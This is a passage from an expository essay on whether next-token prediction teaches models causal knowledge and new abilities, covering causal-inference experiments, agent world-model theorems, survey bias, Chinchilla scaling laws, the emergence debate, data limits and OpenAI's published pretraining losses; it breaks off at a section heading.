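Observed data therefore isn't enough on its own. In *3 layer causal hierarchy*, Pearl says that second-level answers can come from randomised trials or from calculation with a causal model. A trial assigns the treatment by coin toss, so severity can't influence who gets it. A causal model represents knowledge of what influences what. The hospital's calculation relied on such knowledge, because it assumed that severity came before the treatment. If the recorded factor had been a result of the treatment, such as how patients felt a week later,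 the same calculation could have given a wrong answer, and nobody could have told from the numbers in the table which case it was.

### Experiments that people have written about

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that a language model can still gain causal knowledge in pretraining, because "passive data is not necessarily strictly observational". Scientific papers describe experiments and their results, so a model trained on them can learn about the effects of interventions it didn't perform. One paragraph about a randomised trial could reveal what the treatment does, which a million more records from the hospital would not.

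*Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) gives a similar account of where a model's causal knowledge comes from. The model learns patterns in how scientists write about causes, and these patterns match real causes because the scientists understood them. On this account, the model's knowledge should be good where people have published experiments, and much less reliable for a treatment nobody has tested.

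Lampinen and colleagues also tested whether a passive learner could learn how to experiment. They built small artificial systems of five variables, A to E, and changed the causal links from one system to the next. An expert program set each variable in turn, measured how the others changed, and then used the results to maximize one chosen variable. A neural network learned only by imitating recordings of this expert. In every recording, D had no influence on E. The researchers then let the network act in new systems where D was a main influence on E. It found the link through its own experiments and came close to the best possible result. Its choices were closer to the expert's than to those of simpler rules, such as repeating the action that had produced the highest value so far.

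The same team tested Chinchilla 70B, a base model that Delétang and colleagues had used to compress photographs. In the task, one feature of the objects (colour, shape or texture) determined which object earned a reward, and the model could change objects to find out which feature mattered. The prompt contained four worked examples, which covered only two of the three features. Chinchilla could solve cases that depended on the third feature only if the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning.

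These results are compatible with the hierarchy theorem because the network got its knowledge of each new system from its own experiments. The follow-up tests showed that watching the system was not enough. The network had passively learned a procedure for experimenting, from recordings of an expert who experimented perfectly on systems with a handful of variables and no feedback loops.

A learner in the real world usually has both observations and experimental results, and they may conflict. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, created artificial worlds that work like the hospital, where a hidden confounder makes two quantities move in opposite directions even though raising one raises the other. Small transformer models, with about 26 million parameters, saw four records from a world and predicted the result of an intervention. The training targets were always results of interventions,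 and only the type of record varied. Models that saw only observations got the direction wrong in 29 of 50 worlds and right in 7. Models that saw half observations and half interventions got it wrong in 19 and right in 18. Models that saw only interventions got it wrong in 4 and right in 41. Even a perfect method would make about 4 errors because of random noise in the records.

Xun then removed the observations from the mixed records, and the same model, without retraining, chose the right direction in 7 of 9 worlds. So the model could use experimental results, but the misleading correlation overrode them. A model with 0.93 billion parameters still reversed the direction in 32% of cases with mixed records, compared with 6% with interventions alone. These models learned from tables of numbers, so language models trained on thousands of textbooks on confounding may do better.

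Testing those models is harder because they may have memorised the answers. A model asked whether smoking causes cancer can answer from familiar words without analysing anything, so *Caliper* (2026) strips such words from test questions to see how much accuracy depends on them. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) instead assigns causal roles at random. Each of its tasks describes a system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, whose output has dropped. A language model can run up to 15 experiments on about 25 controls and must then recommend a repair, which passes if it achieves at least 90% of the possible improvement.

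In some of these systems, the observed correlation points the wrong way, as in the hospital example. GPT-6 Astra repaired these systems 56% of the time, GPT-6.1 Sol 39% and Claude Opus 5.5 38%, though the two GPT models faced only six such systems, three times each. When the loss had two independent causes, none of the three models succeeded more than 6% of the time. Yet Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 correctly answered all 50 questions in a separate, simpler set that specified which effect to investigate. Models that had tried a working repair almost always recommended it, so the hard part was deciding which experiments to run. Developers had trained all these models well beyond pretraining, so their successes can't be credited to unsupervised learning alone.

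### What good decisions reveal about an agent

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent which makes good decisions under a large enough range of changed conditions must have learned an approximate causal model of whatever produces its data. The paper measures decisions by regret, which is how much worse an agent does on average than the best possible policy. As regret approaches zero, the model implied by the agent's decisions approaches the true one.

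A simple bet shows how decisions can reveal a causal model. Suppose an agent bets at even odds on whether a seed will sprout. The agent knows that someone has boiled a fraction $q$ of the seeds, which kills them, and will water the rest. If a watered seed sprouts with probability $r$, the chance of sprouting is $(1-q)r$, and the best policy is to bet on sprouting whenever this exceeds one half. An observer who raises $q$ and sees the agent switch its bet at $q = 0.375$ can infer that $r = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8$. This is a second-level fact because it describes what happens if someone waters a seed. The proof likewise mixes interventions in different proportions, finds the mixtures at which the best decision changes, and uses these switching points to reconstruct the causal links and their strengths.

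The assumptions are demanding. The agent has to do well under every mixture of simple interventions on every variable in its environment, and it knows which change has taken place. Its decision cannot affect the environment, which holds for bets and diagnoses but not for treatments. Richens and Everitt expect that this condition could be dropped. In their example, a doctor who assesses patients' risks moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. To keep making good assessments without retraining, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms.

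Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, dealt with agents that do change their environment. They considered goals made of up to $n$ steps, such as carrying out a repair in the right order. The agent's failure rate $\delta$ limits how far it falls short of the best possible agent. At $\delta = 0.5$, for instance, it achieves every goal at least half as often. Let $P$ be the true probability that an action leads from one state of the world to another, and $\hat{P}$ the estimate that an observer can extract from the agent's choices. Then

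$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The observer extracts the estimate by giving the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two ways. For example, a maintenance robot might repair a machine itself or fetch an engineer, and a competent robot's choice shows which is more likely to work.

If an action succeeds half the time, and the agent handles goals of up to 101 steps with $\delta = 0.5$, the estimate of that probability is off by at most 0.1. For goals of two steps, the limit is 1, which doesn't rule out any probability. The limit is also loose for rare events. When $P$ is one in a thousand, the permitted error for the 101-step agent is about six times as large as $P$, so an agent can be quite competent without having learned about such events. Richens and colleagues also proved that even perfect choices don't determine a world model if the agent pursues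 only immediate results.

This theorem assumes that the environment is finite, its rules never change, every state can be reached from every other, and the agent sees everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that act partly at random, though choices made partly at random yield a less accurate model.

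Both theorems concern the information in an agent's decisions, not how the agent stores it. A table listing the best action for every goal would also satisfy them, but it would be implausibly large, like the table of sums.

The forecast needs an argument that goes from data to world models and then to decisions, but the theorems start with good decisions and derive a world model. Richens and Everitt also prove the step from model to decisions, showing that anyone who has an accurate causal model and knows what counts as a good outcome can work out decisions that are close to the best. Training across many environments rewards an agent for having such a model, as they point out, but the agent still can't learn it if the data fit several models equally well. In the hospital that never recorded severity, a model would still have only the bottom row of the table, however strongly training rewarded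 good decisions.

### Large samples of the wrong people

Even first-level questions can go wrong when the data come from an unrepresentative part of the population. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the difference between the average in a sample and the average in the whole population:

$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma.$$

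Here $f$ is the fraction of the population in the sample, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, which measures how much people's answers differ. $\rho$ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether that person is in the sample, and it is close to zero in a random sample. If people answer truthfully, the formula follows from algebra, without statistical assumptions.

Meng estimated from a large survey on the 2016 US presidential election that $\rho$ was about −0.005 for supporting Donald Trump, so his supporters were very slightly less likely to report their preference. Suppose 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, respond. The middle factor is then $\sqrt{0.99/0.01} \approx 9.95$ and $\sigma$ is about 0.5, so the survey underestimates Trump's share by 2.5 percentage points, which is the typical error of a random sample of 400 people. If another 2.3 million people responded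 and $\rho$ stayed the same, the whole survey would be about as accurate as a random sample of 800.

The usual calculation of uncertainty ignores $\rho$. For the 2.3 million responses, it gives a standard error of 0.03 points, so the actual error is about 76 times as large as the analyst would expect. The analyst can't find $\rho$ in the sample either, because the sample contains nobody who failed to respond. Meng calls this the big data paradox: the more data people have, the more surely they fool themselves. But as *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) notes, a sample of 99% of the population would be almost free of error even with some bias in how people entered it. Few large datasets come close to that coverage.

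Meng's formula applies to averages, and he left predictions for individuals to later work. The formula doesn't give the error of a language model trained on web text. But people who write a lot online also differ from those who write little, and collecting more of their text would not by itself correct for that difference.

Researchers could check survey estimates of COVID-19 vaccination in the US against the doses counted by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared the CDC's count with three surveys from the first half of 2021. A survey of Facebook users, with about 250,000 responses a week, overestimated the share of adults with at least one dose by 17 percentage points in May. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse, with about 75,000 responses per round,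 was 14 points too high. A panel run by Axios and Ipsos, with about 1,000 responses per round, was off by 4.2 points, and its stated margins of error included the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 rounds. In April, the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

Errors of this size matter for policy because, as Bradley and colleagues note, a ten-point difference near herd immunity could separate containment from exponential growth in infections. Looking at trends instead of levels would not have solved the problem, because the errors grew from January to May.

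Surveys in other countries had similar errors. In India, *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found an average error of 37% in a survey with about 25,000 responses a week and 14% in one with about 2,700. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* found that 29 of 34 surveys differed from the official vaccination rate for people aged 18 to 59 by more than chance would explain.

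The small American panel did better because Ipsos recruited its members from postal addresses drawn at random and gave tablets and internet access to people who had neither. In the Facebook survey, the share of people without a college degree was nearly 20 points too low, and the organisers did not correct for education. But correcting for known differences can still leave large errors. The Census Bureau adjusted for education and race, and its estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May. Its respondents must have differed from other Americans in some way the adjustment didn't cover, perhaps in their politics, just as the hospital's treated patients differed in severity, which nobody had recorded.

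## Training experiments: what more data and compute do to prediction and abilities

The forecast's first claim, that more data and compute improve prediction, is the easiest to test. Researchers train the same kind of model at many sizes and on different amounts of text, measure each model's loss, and fit a scaling law to the results. Developers pay for these experiments because they can usually afford to train their largest model only once, and the scaling law helps them choose its size beforehand.

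### Hoffmann's 400 training runs

In 2020, a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan published scaling laws for language models. The team advised developers with ten times more compute to make their model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind tested this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) with more than 400 training runs. They trained models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens.

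"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" describes an experiment, one of its three methods, in which models of different sizes were trained at nine fixed levels of compute. A larger model uses more compute per token, so it gets fewer tokens. At every level, the loss was lowest for models of intermediate size, because the smallest had too few parameters and the largest saw too little text. As compute rose, the best model size and the best number of tokens grew at about the same rate, so a developer who doubles the parameters should also double the text.

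Part of the disagreement with Kaplan's team came from how the team scheduled the size of its training steps. Training adjusts a model's parameters in steps, which should shrink toward the end of a run. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for all its models and took some readings partway through, when the steps were still large, which made short training look worse than it was.

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss of a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens:

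$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$E$ is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is the entropy of the text. The second term is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The fitted constants were $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$.

For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the second term is 0.083 and the third is 0.163, so the predicted loss is about 1.94. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so using ten times as many parameters and tokens takes 100 times as much compute. The two terms then shrink to 0.038 and 0.086, and the predicted loss falls to about 1.81. In the terms used earlier for GPT-2, the model's uncertainty falls from a choice among 6.9 equally likely tokens to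 a choice among 6.1. This halves the part of the loss that training can reduce, and halving it again would take roughly another hundredfold increase in compute.

These constants turned out to be wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published figure, then refitted the formula and obtained $E = 1.82$, $A = 482$, $B = 2085$, $\alpha = 0.35$ and $\beta = 0.37$. Hoffmann's team had rounded $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13% too large for a typical dataset. Its fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best fit, which made the reported margins of error so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

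| Constants | Loss at 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens | Loss with ten times more of each | Reducible part, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.94 | 1.81 | 0.25 and 0.12 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.97 | 1.89 | 0.16 and 0.07 |

The correction doesn't affect the main pattern, and it supports the advice about dividing compute. The corrected formula gives about 20 tokens per parameter, as Hoffmann's other two methods did, whereas the original constants implied about 70. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), the best ratio stays nearly constant across scales because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nearly equal. But the correction lowers by about a third the estimate of how much a model of this size still has to learn. That estimate depends on $E$, the loss of an infinitely large model trained on infinite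 text, which nobody can measure directly.

Both models in the example are also much larger than any in the runs behind the formula, and such extrapolation can be badly wrong. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs, applied the standard fitting method, and searched for other constants that fitted the same runs at least as well. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in each set. The compute that the curves predicted for a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. More careful fitting would remove some of this difference, but in an artificial example, even curves within 1% of the best possible fit differed 75-fold.

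The curves are so flat at large scales that a tiny difference in loss corresponds to a huge difference in compute. All of them still fall, so the disagreement is mostly about how much compute further progress requires. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that differences in training, evaluation and curve fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions. However, *About Delphi*, the Marin Community's description of a family of base models, refers to a 2026 write-up reporting scaling laws that extrapolate 300 times past the range used to fit them.

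### Chinchilla and Gopher

Hoffmann's team tested its advice on a large model. DeepMind had earlier trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The scaling laws implied that Gopher was about four times too large for the compute used to train it, so the team trained Chinchilla with the same compute but 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens.

Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of a large test collection and did better on most tasks. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Guessing would score 25%, and experts average about 90%. On Winogrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, as in Hinton's example of the trophy and the suitcase, Chinchilla scored 74.9% and Gopher 70.1%.

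The improvement was uneven. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four MMLU subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics. The text the two models generated without prompts was about equally toxic, so better prediction of the training text does not necessarily make a model's output less toxic.

This comparison also covered only two large models, which differed slightly in other ways, such as the program that adjusted their parameters. Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text as Gopher, so its training text may have included more of the test material, and Hoffmann and colleagues gave more weight to tests where this was less likely. Still, the result is hard to explain without the extra text, because Chinchilla had only a quarter of Gopher's parameters.

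*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching from Kaplan's advice to Hoffmann's gives the same gain as 1.75 times more compute for models the size of GPT-2 and 4 times more for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Developers now often train on well over 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a ratio of 20 gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

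### Better text and better models

Hoffmann's formula includes the number of tokens but not their quality. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure the gains from better text and better models separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one public recipe for building a model and one public collection of text, then trained models on different combinations of recipe and collection. Since losses measured on different collections can't be compared, they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple choice.

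At $10^{19}$ arithmetic operations, better data gave an estimated 12-fold gain in efficiency, meaning that a model could reach the same score with a twelfth of the compute. Better models gave an estimated 3.7-fold gain. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent. A sum of one effect for the data and another for the model recipe explained 88% of the variation in scores.

Later data collections were better selected as well as larger. The 2019 collection had about 9 billion tokens from web pages chosen through Reddit, as for GPT-2. Later collections drew on the whole web and used more elaborate filters, such as programs trained to predict which pages improve a model. By Hoffmann's rule, $10^{19}$ operations are enough to train a model on only about 6 billion tokens, which is less than the 2019 collection contained. So most of the 12-fold gain probably came from choosing better text.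 This complicates the idea of learning from raw, unlabelled data, because Reddit users' votes or earlier test results helped to decide which text the models were trained on.

Chinchilla's training used nearly 60,000 times more compute than this very small experiment, and Patel and Han give reasons why their result may not hold for models that large. A small model has little capacity, so poor text harms it more, while a large model may be able to absorb poor text and still learn from the rest. Strict filtering could also leave a large model with so little text that it would have to train on the same pages dozens of times. Better model designs may matter mainly because they keep very large training runs from breaking down or running out of memory, a benefit that an experiment with small models can't measure.

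### The dispute over sudden abilities

A developer can't tell from a falling loss which tasks a model will be able to do. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues argued that many abilities appear suddenly. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating the smaller models' results.

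One example is a set of problems that includes adding and subtracting three-digit numbers. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until training reached about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations, when scores jumped. On MMLU, models trained with about $10^{22}$ operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while those trained with 30 to 50 times as many did clearly better.

Another example is Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla stayed at chance. GPT-3's developers suspected that its design or training objective was the cause, but PaLM, which had a similar design and used more compute, later scored above chance. A lack of improvement with scale is therefore weak evidence that a method has reached its limit.

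Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps result from how the tests are scored. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises their argument that a model's chance of correct reasoning can rise smoothly while a score that accepts only perfect answers appears to jump.

Suppose an answer has five digits, a model gets each digit right with probability $p$, and its errors are independent. The whole answer is then right with probability $p^5$. If $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 in three successively larger models, the share of perfect answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. Giving credit for each correct digit would show steady progress. When Schaeffer and his co-authors replaced all-or-nothing scores with continuous ones, they found mostly smooth curves.

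They objected to treating unpredictability as a sign of emergence when another way of scoring makes the same progress predictable, as *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out. They did not argue that all-or-nothing scores are useless. The jump in perfect answers is what matters to someone deciding whether to rely on a model's sums, because a total with one wrong digit is still wrong.

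Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. On six of their tasks, they found that the loss on the right answers improved even in small models whose scores were flat. But they didn't think partial credit explained every jump, since some occurred on multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single choice. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that the measure Schaeffer's team used to find jumps could miss obvious ones. For example, scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models would fall below its threshold.

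In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared abilities with loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese. During training, they repeatedly tested the models on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. A small model trained for long enough could therefore match a larger one that was earlier in its training.

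On eight of the sets, which covered subjects such as reading comprehension and common sense, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematical word problems, the models stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 and then began to improve. (This figure applies only to Du's own collection of text and way of cutting it into tokens, so it can't be compared with Hoffmann's losses.)

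Du and colleagues tested Schaeffer's explanation by rescoring the exam questions using the probability a model gave to the correct choice. The threshold remained. Another continuous measure, the Brier score, did improve before the threshold, but they argue that it can improve without a model getting better at the task. Scoring therefore explains some jumps but probably not all.

Chance also affects which abilities a model learns. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models trained to add numbers and then tested on longer sums. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its training examples. At many sizes, some models learned to handle longer sums and others failed, with few in between. As models get larger, their performance could therefore improve smoothly with one seed and jump suddenly with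 another. Since developers usually train their largest model only once, they can't easily tell whether a new ability came from its size alone or partly from luck.

### Tasks that don't follow the loss

Even without sudden jumps, loss can be a poor guide to performance on particular tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Scores closely followed a simple formula based on the loss in only 18 of them (39%). In the other 28, scores jumped, varied too much to show a clear curve, rose and fell, showed no trend, or got worse as the models improved at prediction.

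This means that on 61% of the tasks, nobody could have reliably predicted the larger models' scores from those of the smaller ones. The models' better prediction may still have helped on these tasks, because scores can improve noisily or suddenly.

The result also depends on which text researchers use to measure the loss. On CoQA, the test GPT-2 had taken on conversations about documents, models trained on one collection of web text looked better than models trained on another at the same loss. When Lourie and colleagues measured the loss on computer code instead, the order reversed. Small changes to a test can also matter. Scores on a common-sense test went up and down in one study but improved smoothly in another, which offered more answer choices and differed in other details. Lourie and colleagues think better methods may make such predictions more reliable.

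Larger models do worse on some tasks, which researchers call inverse scaling, and these cases fit the forecast least well. Inverse scaling can happen when a question resembles a familiar text. If someone asks for a well-known proverb with a different last word, a larger model may write the usual ending because it has memorized it more strongly. In that case, getting better at predicting text makes the model worse at following the request.

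Further scaling improves performance on some tasks of this sort. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that its makers chose because GPT-3 answered them badly, and according to Wei and colleagues, even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance. Small versions of Gopher also did no better than chance, but the largest scored well above it. Chinchilla, which has fewer parameters than the largest Gopher but was trained on more text, did better still. Without worked examples, it scored 43.6%, compared with Gopher's 29.5%.

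The newest work has made some of the apparently unpredictable scores easier to forecast. Small models score close to zero on hard tests, which leaves no trend to extend, so Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) give the models hints in *Hinted Scaling Laws*. One method shows the model the first part of a worked solution, and another shows it the solution with a random share of the words hidden. In a third, a stronger model that can see the solution influences the choice of each token.

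Scores rose smoothly with more help, and a hint had much the same effect as a larger model. The researchers fitted one formula to both model size and amount of help, then used it to predict scores without help. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, they used Delphi models trained with at most $10^{20}$ operations to predict the score of a model trained with 1,000 times more. The prediction was within 3 percentage points of the actual score of 25.9%, while a standard scaling law fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and tests, hints reduced the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3.

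The smooth curves support Schaeffer's view that models make some progress before it shows up in ordinary scores. They don't show that small models can partly solve the problems by themselves, because a model given half a solution may only need to continue someone else's reasoning. The method also requires tests with worked solutions, so developers still can't apply it to every ability they might hope for or fear. Forecasts for Delphi were much less accurate when the researchers used only one seed at each scale.

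### Who did what to whom

Test scores usually combine many skills, so it helps to look at a simpler part of comprehension. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) studied how much pretraining teaches very small models about who did what to whom in a sentence. For example, a model that reads "The dog took a long walk in the park" should be able to find the answers to "Who took a walk?" and "Where did someone take a walk?"

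The researchers pretrained four models on about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia. They then froze most of each model and trained only its table of word representations and a simple component for marking answers. If the model then answered well, most of the information it needed must already have been in the frozen part. They compared the results with those of a model whose frozen part had never been trained and a model trained fully on the questions.

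| Parameters, without the word table | Untrained model, frozen | Pretrained model, frozen | Pretrained model, fully trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 |
| 3.2 million | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 |
| 18.9 million | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 |
| 56.7 million | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 |

The scores are F1, the measure of word overlap that Radford and colleagues used for GPT-2. Pretraining on next-word prediction alone added 12 to 19 points, so the models did learn something about the roles in a sentence from unlabelled text. But this gain grew only slightly between the two largest models, while the gain from training on labelled questions rose from 8 points in the smallest model to 21 in the largest. Pretraining accounted for 60% of the total gain in the smallest model and 47% in the largest.

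The largest of these models has less than a thousandth of Chinchilla's parameters, so the shares may be quite different in modern systems. The result still shows why good scores after later training can't all be credited to unsupervised learning, even when pretraining supplied some of the necessary information.

### Limits on text and compute

If scaling laws continue to hold, better prediction will depend partly on whether developers can keep finding text. By Hoffmann's rule, a model with one trillion parameters needs about 21 trillion tokens, and a model with ten trillion needs about 216 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues estimated in *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024) that the usable stock of public text written by people was about 300 trillion tokens, though it could be three times smaller or larger. They expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued.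 Patel and Han wrote in September 2026 that the data for the largest models already amounted to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

More compute can't fully make up for a shortage of text. If the text stays at 1.4 trillion tokens, the loss predicted by Hoffmann's formula can't fall below $E + B/D^{\beta}$, however large the model becomes. This limit is 1.85 with the original constants and 1.89 with the corrected ones. With either set of constants, the limit is slightly higher than the predicted loss for the model in the earlier example, which had ten times more parameters and text.

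Developers can use the same text more than once, as DeepMind did with Chinchilla's Wikipedia text, which it used 3.4 times. Hoffmann's formula was not fitted to repeated data, so Muennighoff and colleagues extended it in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). They found that up to about four passes through a text are almost as good as new text, but that the benefit of further passes shrinks toward zero. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that their formula wrongly implies that more repetition never raises the loss. It can, because a model may start to memorise its training text and get worse at predicting other text.

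Another option is synthetic data, text that models write. Patel and Han say the leading developers use it widely, but did not test whether it can extend a collection without making models worse. They have no particular reason to expect that it can't, but they think progress in pretraining would stall if it couldn't. NELL's errors about "cloud layer" show the danger of a program learning from its own output. Synthetic text can correct a model's mistakes only if something else checks it, such as a person, a stronger model or a program that runs the code. A model trained on checked text is no longer learning from unlabelled data alone.

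Data selection could also keep improving. Patel and Han report AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could find better training data by training models on different collections and comparing the results. That might speed up the kind of progress that Patel and Han credit for the 12-fold gain, although even the best selection can't add facts that nobody has written down.

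Compute has been easier to increase than text. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At that rate, the hundredfold increase in the worked example would take about three years.

Developers can also use more compute when a model answers a question instead of when it learns. In the simplest version, the model produces many answers to the same problem. *Scaling Laws*, a set of lecture notes, reports that the share of problems with at least one right answer rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of attempts, so going from 10 attempts to 100 helps about as much as going from 1 to 10. But the person or program using the answers still has to recognise the right one, which is easy for code that can be checked with tests and much harder for advice about a medical treatment.

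## Developers' records: how much came from unsupervised learning?

Griffiths and Musolesi could separate the effects of pretraining and later training because they trained every model themselves. People who use ChatGPT or Claude see only the combined result. For years the developers kept their pretraining losses private, so outsiders couldn't tell how much of the progress since GPT-3.5 came from better prediction. In late 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic published some of these figures.

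Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the losses of the company's base models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argued that the many techniques of modern AI are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from the much simpler process of training a predictor on a very large body of data. He therefore proposed loss as a common measure of progress. Developers could set limits based partly on loss and stay below each one until they understood and monitored their models well enough to go further.

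### OpenAI's 13 base models

The series covers 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested them all on the same sample of its own code, held out of training. Aubard (2026), in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*, reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for an unnamed recent model. A loss of $L$ means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of $e^{-L}$, so these losses correspond to probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47%. They can't be compared with Hoffmann's losses, which were measured on other text.

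Most of the improvement came at the two ends of the period. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models, which write long chains of reasoning before answering. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model with a lower loss.

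METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, fitted two straight lines to the series, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. With other ways of drawing the lines, the later rate is four to ten times the earlier one, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

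It is hard to know how much a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 matters, because nobody knows the entropy of OpenAI's code, the part of the loss that no predictor can remove. If the entropy were 0.6, GPT-4's loss would have been 0.31 above it and the newer model's 0.16, so OpenAI would have removed about half of the removable loss. If the entropy were 0.3, OpenAI would have removed only about a quarter.

### Why the loss fell faster in 2026

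The sudden change could have come from OpenAI applying delayed improvements all at once, rather than from discovering a much better way to train. A LessWrong user called gw suggests this in *gw's Shortform* (2026). Greg Brockman of OpenAI had described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw regards it as common knowledge that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining during those two years. Once the company had solved its problems, it could have combined the delayed improvements and used computing power that had built up in the meantime. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks that any more exciting explanation should have to be better than this one.

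The explanations lead to different forecasts. If OpenAI was catching up, the loss should fall more slowly once the delayed improvements are used up. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks a similar burst of pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027, and that he expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. The loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months at the recent rate, but would take nearly three years at the old one.

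Part of the pattern could also come from the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. Suppose GPT-4 cuts a file into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.91, for a total loss of 910. If a new tokenizer cuts the same file into 950 longer tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well has the same total loss but an average of 0.96. An uncorrected change of this kind would hide real progress after GPT-4 and could make the flat stretch look flatter than it was, but it wouldn't affect comparisons among models with the same tokenizer.

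The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact, and OpenAI concedes that its test set is small. Another worry is that newer models train on more code, so they may have improved more at predicting code than at anything else. Ivanov found some evidence against this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. He measured the losses of 19 models with public parameters on code, web text and miscellaneous data from after the models' training. The three sets of losses were strongly correlated, so models that predicted code better generally predicted other text better too. OpenAI's models might still differ from these.

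### GPT-4o and o3

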